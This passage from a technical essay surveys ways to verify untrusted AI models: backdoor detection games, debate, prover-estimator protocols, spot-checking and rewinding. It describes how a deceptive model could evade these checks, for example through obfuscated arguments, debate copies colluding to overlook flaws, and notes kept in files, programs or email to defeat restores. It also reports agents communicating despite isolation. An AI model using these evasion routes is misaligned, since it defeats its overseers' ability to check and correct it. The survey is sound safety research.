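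The defender can read the function's complete description and draw more sample inputs. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. The class is defendable if the defender can win with high probability against every such attacker.

The random trigger makes defence possible. Without it, the attacker could take two functions that almost always agree, choose an input on which they differ, and call either one the original. The defender could not tell from the functions which one was the original.

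The attacker also has to commit to the original function before seeing the trigger. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose an original that returns yes on it and an altered function that returns yes on some other random input. This would remove a backdoor instead of adding one, and the defender would see much the same thing in both cases, a function that returns yes on one input and a different input on which it returns no.

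### Defence by learning the function again

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends on ε and on the class's VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function matching every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, rules that approve a loan when income is above some cutoff have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer to a single applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer.

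For a class with VC dimension *d*, Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is about:

max(½, 1 − *c* · *d* · ε)

Here *c* always lies between two fixed positive numbers. The defender can therefore win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

If ε is about 1/*d* or more, the attacker can use *d* inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers. The attacker picks an original function at random and changes its answer only on the trigger. The altered function looks as ordinary as the original, so the defender can do little better than guess.

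When ε is small enough, the defender can win by learning the function again. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) sample inputs, records the suspect function's answers, and learns a new function from them. A sample this small has at most about a one in five chance of including any input on which the original and altered functions disagree, so the new function usually predicts what the original would have answered. The defender repeats this many times with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the result differs from the suspect function's answer.

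If *d* is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the proof limits the defender's chance of error to about 1.5%. If ε is one in 1,000, the same calculation gives no guarantee.

This method takes exponential time in its general form. But if a polynomial-time algorithm can approximately learn every function in the class from examples, the defender can use it to win in polynomial time.

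### Defence by looking at how the function works

A class of functions can be easier to defend against backdoors than to learn. A decision tree, for example, checks one bit of its input at a time, following a branch based on each result until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can catch a backdoor by running the tree once and counting how many bits it checks.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 end points, and the altered tree may differ from the original on at most one in 2⁴⁰ inputs. One in 2²⁰ random inputs reaches a given end point that depends on 20 different bits. A random input therefore has at most about a 0.1% chance of reaching any end point that depends on 20 or more bits.

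The trigger follows one path through each tree, and every input that follows both paths gets different answers from the two trees. Since such inputs can make up at most one in 2⁴⁰ of all inputs, the two paths together must check at least 40 bits. The original's path almost certainly checks fewer than 20, so the altered tree's path must check more than 20. The defender can raise the alarm whenever an input's path checks more than 20 bits.

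Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because it examines how a function reaches its answer instead of learning a substitute. They know of few examples, and some obvious ideas for finding more don't work. For instance, a defender who looks for unusual signals inside a logical formula can miss a backdoor. The paper gives a formula with a backdoor that only one input activates, even though every combination of signals at each step occurs for at least one in eight random inputs.

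### Why general circuits have no efficient defence

For small enough ε, a defender with unlimited computing power can win even for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that these circuits are essentially as expressive as neural networks. But a polynomial-time defender can't do noticeably better than a coin flip if two cryptographic tools exist.

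One tool is a puncturable pseudorandom function, which uses a secret key to produce answers that look random. The key's owner can make a punctured key, which still gives the right answer for every input except one and reveals nothing useful about the missing answer. The other tool is an obfuscator, which rewrites a program so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour the rewritten one came from.

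The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program containing the full key. To build the altered function, the attacker punctures the key at the trigger, writes in the wrong answer for that one input, and obfuscates the result. The proof gets from the original to the altered function in two steps:

1. Replace the full key with the punctured key and write in the correct answer for the trigger. The program behaves exactly as before, so the obfuscator hides the change.
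2. Replace the correct answer with the wrong one. The punctured key gives no usable clue about which answer is correct, so an efficient defender can't notice this change either.

Neither step makes a noticeable difference, so the defender can't tell the original function from the altered one, even if they have the trigger. Checking inputs during use therefore doesn't always detect alterations that inspection beforehand misses.

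### Where the likeness to a deceptive model ends

In ARC's analogy, the original function is a model that always cooperates and the altered function is a deceptive one. The trigger is an input that makes the deceptive model misbehave, such as convincing evidence that it is no longer in training. ARC points out that this treats the training process as the attacker. The analogy fails in three ways, some favouring the attacker and some the defender.

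A deceptive model is harder to defend against than a model with a random trigger, because it chooses when to misbehave by reasoning about its situation. Defence by relearning works because its samples are likely to miss a randomly chosen trigger, but a new model trained to copy a deceptive one might learn the same reasoning. ARC argues that ε should be small enough for defence to be possible, since a model that misbehaved often enough to make ε large would probably be caught and corrected during training. But the formula for the defender's chance of winning applies only to random triggers, so it is less reassuring than it appears.

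Having no outside saboteur both helps and hurts the defender. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a punctured key inside a perfect obfuscator. But researchers already struggle to understand how trained networks work, so a deceptive model could be hard to inspect even though nobody tried to hide anything. A model that became deceptive in training may also have no clean original to recover, whereas the game starts with an honest function that the attacker then alters. ARC also worries that many methods that favour simpler or more general models could favour deceptive ones.

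Developers' clearest advantage as defenders is that they can observe the whole training process, including the data. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender with the attacker's full key could easily catch their circuit backdoor by using the key to calculate the correct answer to any input and comparing it with the circuit's answer. Training records might similarly help developers work out when a model is deceiving them. However, the key is short and gives the correct answer directly, while a training record is enormous, and nobody knows how to use one to work out what a cooperative model would have done.

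For deceptive models, mechanistic defences also look more promising than relearning. If a monitor could recognise the internal process a model uses to determine whether it is in training, it wouldn't matter that the trigger isn't random. ARC suggests studying new versions of the game closer to this situation. In one, the defender can see every step of the attacker's computation, just as developers can record every step of training. In another, the attacker can choose the trigger, but only from inputs that pass a resource-intensive test.

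## Proofs that hold against a stronger prover

Developers who can't tell whether a model is deceptive may still be able to check its answers. For some problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, and the check works no matter how capable the model is.

Suppose an untrusted program multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, and returns a table C. The usual method takes a trillion multiplications. To check the result, the user picks a list *r* of 10,000 random zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. The check takes about 300 million.

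The two sides always match if C is correct, and differ at least half the time if C has a wrong entry. One bit of *r* lines up with the wrong entry, and flipping it changes the difference between the two sides in that row, so at most one of the bit's two values can make them match. Twenty checks with fresh random bits will therefore miss an error less than one time in a million. The user only has to assume that the program can't access *r* before it produces C.

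### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The two exchange messages, with the verifier making some of its choices at random, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the two standard requirements:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover always convinces the verifier.
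- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier with more than a small probability.

Soundness is statistical if it holds even against provers with unlimited computing power. If it holds only against provers that run in polynomial time, it is computational, and cryptographers call the protocol an argument instead of a proof. Arguments usually assume that the prover can't solve some hard problem, so a prover that can solve it might get false claims accepted.

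A weak verifier can do better than the weak filters that Ball and colleagues studied, because a prover has to supply evidence for its claim. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time. But the honest prover may also need exponential time, which no real model has. Later researchers therefore designed doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is much faster. These proofs hold even against a dishonest prover with unlimited computing power.

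### Checking a program by questioning it

In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied similar ideas to software that might have bugs. Their program checker takes a program and one input, and can run the program on other inputs. The checker almost certainly passes a program that is right on every input, and almost certainly reports a bug if the program is wrong on the given input.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, meaning that relabelling the points of one can produce the other. Suppose the program claims that networks G and H have different structures. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, relabels its points at random, and asks the program whether the result has the same structure as G. If the claim is true, a correct program answers "yes" when the checker chose G and "no" when it chose H. If the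 claim is false, the relabelled network doesn't reveal which one the checker chose, so the program gives the expected answer only half the time. The chance that a false claim passes twenty rounds is about one in a million.

The checker certifies one answer, not the whole program, so it can be useful even when nobody knows what else the program might do. But Blum and Kannan assumed that the program's answer to a question doesn't depend on earlier questions. A prover can adjust its answers based on what it was asked before, as can an AI agent with a memory. Their checkers also need an exact mathematical definition of a correct answer.

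### Human judgement as a black box

No such definition exists for a claim like "this contract protects the client". Researchers instead describe the task as a computation that consults an oracle, which represents a person's judgement. The verifier can ask the person a few questions but can't examine how the person reaches an answer. A proof relativizes if it still works when the computation consults an oracle like this. Chen and colleagues cite the view of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

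Shamir's proof doesn't relativize, meaning that it doesn't carry over to computations that consult a black box, because it turns logic into algebra. It writes "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, so "*x* and *y*" becomes *x* · *y*, and "not *x*" becomes 1 − *x*. The verifier can then ask about other values, such as *x* = 17. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so checking a random point will almost certainly expose a lie about a polynomial. But if the black box is a lawyer judging a contract, the lawyer can only judge one in which a condition is true or false, not one in which it is 17. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that some of the main theorems about interactive proofs are false for computations with a black box.

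*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) describes a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no protocol can efficiently check every computation that consults a black box, even if the verifier can ask the prover questions and the prover's computing power is limited.

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve all of them. If the lawyer would reject just one, a dishonest prover can lie about that clause and report the other answers correctly. A verifier that asks the lawyer about 300 random clauses has a 3% chance of checking the one the prover lied about. The verifier needs a further assumption to do better without asking about most of the clauses.

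### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that a second AI model should look for the bad clause. One model claims that the contract is acceptable and the other tries to show that it isn't. Each gains when the other loses. If the second model names the clause, the lawyer only has to read that clause. For more complicated claims, the first model splits its claim into smaller ones and its opponent picks one to dispute, until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

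"AI Safety via Debate" proves that debate can settle any problem solvable with polynomial memory, and this result relativizes. Each such problem can be restated as whether one player can force a win in a game of limited length, so the debaters can play the game and the judge only has to evaluate the final position. But an honest debater may need to do exponential work to play perfectly.

In the doubly-efficient debate that Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proposed in 2023, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In a simple version, one debater writes down every step of the computation. The other does the same computation and points to the first step where the two disagree. The verifier then checks only that step, which takes at most one human judgement. More computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because a false result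 requires a wrong step somewhere.

They also proved a version for human judgements that vary at random. In both versions, the number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. But the models must be able to write out their reasoning in enough detail that people could check every step, given enough time. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why each piece of the code works.

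### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Debaters that leave out these details face another problem. Suppose a model claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The model divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, so it knows that one of the ten claims is false. But to find out which one, it would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

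An opponent that picks a range at random has a one in ten chance of choosing the one with the flaw. The dishonest model then splits the chosen range into ten more. After six rounds, the opponent has only a one in a million chance of having followed the flaw all the way, so the dishonest model usually wins even though both models know that its claim is false.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had emerged naturally in experiments.

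### The prover-estimator protocol

Their solution, first circulated in 2025, doesn't require the opponent to find the flaw. The 2026 version corrects an error in the original main theorem. The prover makes a claim, and the estimator gives a probability that it is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
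2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these conflict with its earlier estimate in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points and the estimator loses them.
4. The prover picks a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover also earns points at the start if the estimator's first probability favours its claim.

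In the example with the large number, the estimator can give the original claim a probability near zero and each of the ten subclaims a probability of 90%. The prover doesn't know which range contains the factor either, so it will probably pick a true subclaim, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If it splits that subclaim the same way, the error shrinks to about one point, so the prover gains very little by hiding the flaw.

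An honest prover can lose in the same way. If a conclusion depends on all ten subclaims, an estimator can doubt each one slightly and reject the conclusion, and nobody can distinguish this from the dishonest case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

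When a conclusion needs all ten subclaims to be true, ρ is 10. In one example of a stable argument, the question is whether most studies of a drug support it, and two-thirds do. Reversing the result would require changing a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ is 4. Without a stable argument, the protocol may reject a true claim, which makes it less useful, but it is no less safe because an honest estimator can still defeat a false claim.

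The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims. That term is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its claims into very few parts. The guarantee applies to average scores over many questions, not to every debate. According to UK AISI, the proof that an honest prover wins also assumes the prover can estimate probabilities accurately enough to know which subclaim to pick.

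### How much the opponent has to be trusted

Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful, and the right incentives for both. Whether the models must be equally able depends on the protocol. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest model only has to be able to do the task itself, however powerful its opponent is. In a protocol with an estimator, the estimator may need much more computing power than the prover.

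The condition on truthfulness is harder to meet. Neither model has to value honesty for its own sake, because each earns points by exposing the other. But the theorems only prove that a winning honest strategy exists, and training still has to find it. The models could also cooperate instead of competing. If both are copies of a model with the wrong goal, one could deliberately overlook a flaw in what the other says, just as copies in a vote could all approve the same bad action.

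### Spot-checking a single prover

Chen and colleagues replace the opponent with a requirement that the computation be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers never changes the result. To get a false result, a prover must then falsify more than that fraction, and random checks can find some of the wrong answers.

Suppose a model sorts 100,000 customer complaints and reports that most are about late deliveries. A person who read them all would find that only 49% are. The model must therefore have at least 1% of the answers wrong. If the verifier picks 300 complaints at random and a person reads those, the chance of missing every wrong answer is at most:

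0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

| Random checks | Chance of missing every wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 700 | 0.09% |
| 1,375 | 1 in a million |

These figures would be the same for 100 million complaints and don't depend on the model's capability. Every 69 additional checks halve the chance of missing every error, so the number of checks behaves like a security parameter. This works because robustness guarantees that a false report requires a minimum share of wrong answers. If the true figure were 49.99%, though, about ten wrong answers would be enough to produce the false report, and 300 checks would probably miss them all.

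The prover must fix its answers before it learns which ones the verifier will check. One of Chen and colleagues' protocols enforces this in five steps:

1. The prover does the whole computation and records every question to the person, along with the answer. In practice, a model would predict most of these answers.
2. It sends the verifier a short commitment to the complete list. The commitment is a hash tree, which condenses the list into a short code but lets the prover reveal single entries later.
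3. It uses a cryptographic argument to prove that it knows a list that matches the commitment and leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals those entries.
5. The verifier puts the same questions to the person, and accepts only if all the answers match and the cryptographic checks succeed.

A prover with unlimited computing power could find two lists with the same short code, then decide which one to reveal after seeing the chosen positions. This protocol is therefore sound only against polynomial-time provers.

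### Soundness against unlimited provers

Two of their other protocols are sound however much computing power the prover has. They rely on the true list of questions and answers not depending on the prover, since the task determines the questions and the person determines the answers. The verifier uses an interactive proof of proximity, which lets it read a few entries of a long list and reject if the list is far from every list that would give the claimed result. The prover supplies those entries. The person confirms the answers, and another interactive proof confirms that the questions are the ones that arise in the computation.

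The task is harder if later questions depend on earlier answers, because the prover could describe one list at first and a slightly different one later. To prevent this, the prover first sends checksums, short summaries that distinguish similar lists. The verifier then works from the last group of questions back to the first.

The table compares the costs of all four protocols, leaving out constants and factors that grow slowly.

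| Condition | Can later questions depend on earlier answers? | Sound against | Questions to the black box | Rounds | Verifier's computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust computation | No | Unlimited provers | σ/ε | *D* | σ(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust computation | Yes | Unlimited provers | σ*d*/ε | *dD* | σ*d*(εℓ*D* + 1/ε + *n*) |
| Robust computation | Yes | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + *n* |
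| Black box is a low-degree polynomial | Yes | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Almost constant | *n* |

Here *n* is the size of the input, ℓ is the number of questions in the whole computation, *d* is the number of groups they fall into, and *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps. The protocols that are sound against unlimited provers accept a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ).

The main drawback of soundness against unlimited provers is the extra machine time. With a million questions and ε = 1%, the term εℓ*D* alone is 10,000 times the length of the longest chain. Many developers would probably accept computational soundness instead, since a model would have to break a well-tested hash function to exploit the weaker guarantee.

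The protocol for polynomials needs only one question because a false polynomial differs from the true one at almost every point. Engineers can encode a database as a polynomial, but they can't encode a person's judgement this way.

Goldwasser and Kalai developed a version in which the prover sends one short proof and can update it after each step of a long task. This version is sound only against efficient provers, and the verifier needs a secret key to hide which answers it will check. A prover that knew which ones could answer those honestly and falsify the rest. Guan and colleagues achieved soundness against unlimited provers by letting the verifier return the prover to an earlier state.

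### Which tasks are robust

Requiring robustness excludes many important tasks. Chen and colleagues use the 2023 debate paper's example of checking a long legal contract. But a contract isn't robust if one comma can ruin it, and that paper also mentions misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. This corrects scattered human errors, but it may not stop a dishonest prover, which can concentrate its lies on one clause. Suppose 101 people review each of the 10,000 clauses, giving 1,010,000 answers. To get a bad clause approved, the prover needs to falsify at most 51 answers, or about one in 20,000. With one reviewer per clause, it would have to falsify one answer in 10,000. Chen and colleagues leave to future work the questions of which realistic tasks are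 robust and how redundancy could help.

Human inconsistency can also make the verifier reject an honest prover. If a model's predictions differ from the person's answers 2% of the time, all 300 checks will match only about once in 400 attempts. The verifier could allow some mismatches if false results require many more. For example, if a false result needs at least 10% wrong answers, a verifier that accepts up to 17 mismatches in 300 would almost always accept the honest model and accept a false result less than 1% of the time.

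### Signed answers

Another approach is to have whoever supplies the answers sign them digitally. The prover then proves that it used only signed answers, so it can't alter any of them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) notes that this requires neither an honest opponent nor a robust computation. The verifier must instead trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to protect the signing key. The proof is also sound only against provers that can't forge signatures.

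Signing works well for a database or a laboratory that already records its results. It does much less to save human effort, because a person would have to answer every question in the computation and sign each answer. In a debate or a spot-check, the model predicts most of the answers and people judge only a few.

### What a verified answer leaves open

These protocols work only for claims that a developer can express as a suitable computation. Chen and colleagues' verifier is too weak to do the computation but has a description of it. Nobody has such a description for a question like whether a plan to reorganise a hospital will work. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to find protocols for tasks that people don't know how to do.

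The human answers must also be good enough. If people consistently misjudge something, the verifier will accept a valid proof of the wrong result. A stronger prover may make this worse when it writes the statements that people judge, because it can search for false statements they would approve. This is another form of optimization pressure, and a theorem that treats human answers as correct by definition doesn't cover it.

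*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), by Marie Buhl and co-authors, explicitly assumes good human input and lists four things a developer would have to show: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that the system rarely makes mistakes there, that the error rate won't rise during use, and that the remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome. An occasional wrong answer may be tolerable from a research assistant, but not from an agent that can take irreversible actions.

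Proving one answer correct also doesn't restrict what else the model does. A model could count the complaints correctly, pass every check and still email the customers' details to a stranger.

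## When the verifier controls the prover's machine

AI developers can pause a model that runs on their own hardware, save its state, restore it later, run many copies and read every number inside it. A defender can't do this to an outside attacker's programs, because they run on the attacker's own computer. Cryptographers have studied restoring a program to an earlier state for decades, but mostly as a step in security proofs or as an attack.

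### Rewinding as an attack

Rewinding means returning a program to an earlier state and continuing from there. Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues show in *Identification Protocols Secure Against Reset Attacks* how rewinding breaks a well-known way of proving one's identity. Alice publishes two numbers, *N* and *u*, and wants to prove that she knows a secret number *s* whose square leaves the remainder *u* when divided by *N*. Nobody knows a fast way to find *s* if *N* is the product of two large unknown primes.

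1. Alice picks a random number *r* and sends *r*².
2. The verifier replies with a random bit.
3. If the bit is 0, Alice sends *r*. If it is 1, she sends *r* · *s*.
4. The verifier squares her answer and checks that it equals *r*² or *r*² · *u*, depending on the bit.

All the numbers are remainders after division by *N*. An impostor can prepare for only one of the two possible bits, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the impostor. A single answer reveals nothing about *s* because *r* is random.

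Suppose *N* is 77, *s* is 10 and *u* is 23. Alice's smart card picks *r* = 6 and sends 36. A thief who has the card sends the bit 0 and gets 6. The thief then returns the card to its state after the first step, sends the bit 1 and gets 60. Dividing 60 by 6 gives the secret, 10.

According to Bellare and colleagues, every identification scheme that works by proving knowledge of a secret fails in this way, because cryptographers define "knowing" a secret through rewinding. A program knows a secret if an efficient procedure, called an extractor, could recover it by running and resetting the program. The extractor is normally only part of a security proof, but a thief who can reset the card can run it.

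*Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) points out that someone can reset an ordinary smart card by disconnecting its power. It presents proofs that reveal nothing except that the claim is true, even if the verifier restarts the prover many times with the same random numbers. In this model, the verifier in effect questions many clones of the prover, each unaware of the others.

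In these cases, an attacker resets an honest prover, but with an AI model, the developer does the resetting and the prover may be the attacker.

### Cross-examining an earlier copy

Alignment researchers had a similar idea while testing debate with people playing the AI models. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 experiments at OpenAI that used physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. Dishonest debaters exploited vague wording. When an opponent attacked a claim, they said they had meant something else.

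The researchers therefore let each debater question a copy of the opponent, taken when the opponent made the claim. If a debater wrote "the ice is less dense", the opponent could ask the copy whether "the ice" included the bubble. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't choose the most convenient meaning. A dishonest debater has to either work out every detail in advance, which makes the flaw easier to attack, or risk having copies contradict each other.

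Nobody can copy a person, so the researchers approximated copying, for example with teams of two, and this seemed to help. They also proved that cross-examination makes debate much more powerful in theory, extending it to problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. But cross-examination still requires an honest opponent to ask the questions.

### Rewindable interactive proofs

Guan and colleagues use rewinding to check a single model without an honest opponent. In their rewindable interactive proof, the verifier can return the prover to any earlier point in the conversation and continue from there. They describe the prover as a function that takes the verifier's messages so far and gives the next reply, and the verifier may call this function on any sequence of messages. The proof is sound if no such function can get a false claim accepted with more than a small probability.

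This definition is weaker than ordinary soundness because it covers only provers that the verifier can rewind. After a rewind, the prover's reply can't depend on anything the verifier did between the restored point and the rewind.

To see why this helps, suppose a map has four regions that all border one another. A model falsely claims that three colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. The verifier picks two regions at random and asks for their colours. If it asks for both in a single conversation, the model can name any two different colours, and the verifier will never detect the false claim.

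If the verifier instead asks about one region, rewinds the model and asks about another, the model must answer the second question without knowing the first. The answers it would give about the four regions therefore form a complete colouring, even if it never worked one out. With only three colours, at least two regions must share a colour, so each check has at least a one in six chance of exposing the false claim. After 50 checks, the model's chance of escaping detection is at most about one in 9,000.

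The same reasoning works for much longer records. Let *m*₁ to *m*ₖ be the verifier's messages up to the restored point, and let *P* be the prover's function. The prover's answer about position *q* of the record is:

*s*(*q*) = *P*(*m*₁, …, *m*ₖ, *q*)

The earlier messages stay the same and only *q* changes, so the answers form one fixed record *s*. A dishonest prover therefore does no better than one that wrote down *s* before the questions began.

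This argument holds even if the prover knows the whole protocol, including that the verifier will rewind it. Behavioural tests are less reliable if the model recognises them, but this check doesn't require the model to be unaware of it.

### Checking a long computation

In a large record, a single error would be hard to find by checking a few positions. Guan and colleagues therefore have the prover store the record using an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that any two valid records differ in many places. They use the code to check a computation that consults a black box, such as a person's judgement:

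1. The prover does the computation and encodes a record of every step, including the black box's answers. It keeps the record instead of sending it.
2. The verifier checks that the record leads to the claimed result if the black box's answers are right. It asks for one position at a time and restores the prover before each question.
3. The verifier picks some of the black box's answers at random and, with the prover's help, recovers them and the questions they belong to.
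4. The verifier puts those questions to the black box itself, and accepts only if all the answers match and the other checks succeed.

As in the protocols of Chen and colleagues, the computation must be robust, so that a false result requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be wrong. The verifier checks about 1.8/ε answers, or 180 if ε is 1%, and has at most a one in six chance of missing all the wrong ones. The other steps can each fail with a probability of at most 1/12, in two ways, so the total chance of accepting a false result is at most:

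1/6 + 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/3

The verifier can repeat the check with new random choices, restoring the prover to its initial state each time. Thirteen runs reduce the chance of accepting a false result to less than one in a million, so the number of runs behaves like a security parameter.

The theorem holds against a prover with unlimited computing power and doesn't rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions. An honest prover's time grows in proportion to the length of the computation. The verifier needs to read a description of the computation once, which takes about as long as the computation itself, but it can then check results for many inputs. The verifier's time for each input depends mainly on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε. This avoids most of the extra machine time that the protocols of Chen and colleagues need against unlimited provers.

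Classical proof systems get a similar effect by questioning two provers that can't communicate. Guan and colleagues show that two such provers can replace a rewindable one. The verifier asks one prover all the questions and repeats one of them, chosen at random, to the other to check that the answers match. If there are 100 questions, a single run may be guaranteed to catch a false claim only 1% of the time, so the verifier needs many more runs.

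### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested how many resources their protocol uses on images of handwritten digits. A small classifier predicts the digit from six of an image's pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and reports whether most of its predictions match a given digit. The classifier is the black box, so the goal is for the verifier to query it as little as possible.

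The table gives median results for up to 50 images, with times as multiples of the time needed to do the whole computation directly.

| Classifier answers in the computation | Answers the verifier checked | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 | 117 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.17 | 61 |
| 67 million (2²⁶) | 80 | 0.12 | 59 |

The number of checks hardly changes because it depends on ε, which was about 0.31 at every size. The researchers wanted at most a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of missing every wrong answer, which takes 77 checks when ε = 0.31. The verifier became faster than direct computation at about seven million answers, and at the largest size it took about an eighth of the time.

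These times probably understate the benefit for real oversight. The researchers precomputed the classifier's answers, so each one took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If each answer required a person or a large model, asking 80 questions instead of 67 million would matter far more than the other overhead.

But the task was too simple to need a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated the majority without one by sampling about as many of the classifier's answers as it did in the protocol. They also chose images for which the computation was robust, so the results don't show how often useful tasks are robust. All the provers in the reported runs were honest, so the experiment measured the resources the protocol uses, and the evidence that it catches dishonest provers is the mathematical proof.

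In a second experiment, the researchers adapted Flock, one of the fastest proof systems, to use rewinding. Flock proves that someone has calculated a large batch of hashes correctly. With rewinding, the prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 on the largest batch.

Some of this gain comes from leaving out the commitments that Flock uses to fix the prover's record. Without them, the prover can also skip parts of the encoding until the verifier asks for them. The rest comes from a lower security setting. Flock's prover works alone and can keep trying until it finds a false proof that passes, so Flock is designed to make this take about 2¹²⁸ steps. With rewinding, the verifier sees every attempt, so the researchers considered a failure probability of about 2⁻⁴⁰ acceptable. That seems reasonable if developers investigate failed attempts, but less so if they let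 the model try again.

### Memory outside the snapshot

The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. In the map example, the model could write "region 2, red" in a file. After the verifier restores the model, it could read the file and choose a different colour for the next region.

Even a clock could be enough to make the answers differ. If a model answers "red" in one second and "blue" in the next, a verifier that asks its questions a second apart will always get different colours. The snapshot must also include the random numbers that the model uses to pick its tokens.

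A language model without tools is fairly easy to restore to an earlier point in a conversation. Its parameters don't change during the conversation, so the developer only has to delete the later text. The developer can train the model between checks, but not between two questions in the same check, because training could carry information from one question to the next.

Agents are harder to restore because they also use files and running programs. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes popular agent software that undoes an agent's edits with Git, which tracks changes to files, but leaves the agent's programs running. A dishonest agent could keep a note in one of those programs. Saving everything also takes longer. Copying the files alone can take up to ten seconds, so a hundred restores could take about 17 minutes. Guan and colleagues treat saving and restoring as instant.

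A developer can restore an agent's whole machine but not the outside systems it has used. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists remote services, payment systems, mailboxes and databases among the things that keep their state when an agent is restored to an earlier one. An agent with an email account could therefore send itself a message and read it after the restore. The theorem allows the prover to consult a black box only if its answers never depend on earlier questions. The prover could therefore consult a read-only copy of a website but not a live site with a comment section.

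Restoring an agent can also cause harm by accident. If a developer restores an agent to a point before it paid an invoice, the agent may pay again. The payment service may not recognise the duplicate if the second request has a different reference. *ACRFence* (2026) reports that agents issued different tool calls after a restore and got past duplicate detection.

Developers can avoid most of these problems by checking the model in a sealed environment without tools, but the check then covers only work that the model can do there. They also have to be sure that the environment is sealed. Running separate copies is equivalent to rewinding only if the copies can't communicate, and OpenAI's agents communicated in July 2026 despite their supposed isolation. If a model gained control of the program that takes the snapshots, developers could no longer rely on rewinding.

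### Reading the parameters

Developers can also read a model's parameters and record every calculation it makes. A cryptographer would consider an attacker with this access very powerful, because it could read a secret key from memory. But a model's goals aren't stored as a number in a known place. *quick takes on ai is easy to control* describes a huge gap between having the parameters and understanding them. Its author considers access to the parameters a reason for hope, but thinks the slow pace of research on interpreting them undermines that hope. The results on backdoors also show that even a complete description of a program can hide what it does on rare inputs.

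Developers can learn something about a model without understanding its parameters by running two identical copies with the same random numbers and changing one sentence in the input. For example, they could ask both copies to review a program, but tell only one that the program will go into use. If that copy approves the program and the other finds a flaw, the difference must come from the changed sentence. No one can run this experiment as cleanly on a person, who would remember the first version. However, the method only reveals the effects of changes that developers think to try.

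The extractor recovered Alice's secret by dividing one answer by the other, and anyone could confirm the result by squaring it. Nobody has a similar calculation for recovering a model's goals from the answers of two copies, or a reliable way to confirm that those goals are correct.

### Choosing what the model reads

During a test, developers can control everything the model reads. They can try thousands of versions of a situation without the earlier ones making the model suspicious, though it can still notice something artificial in the current one. Developers also have to guess which situations the model will meet in use, when users and web pages supply much of the input.

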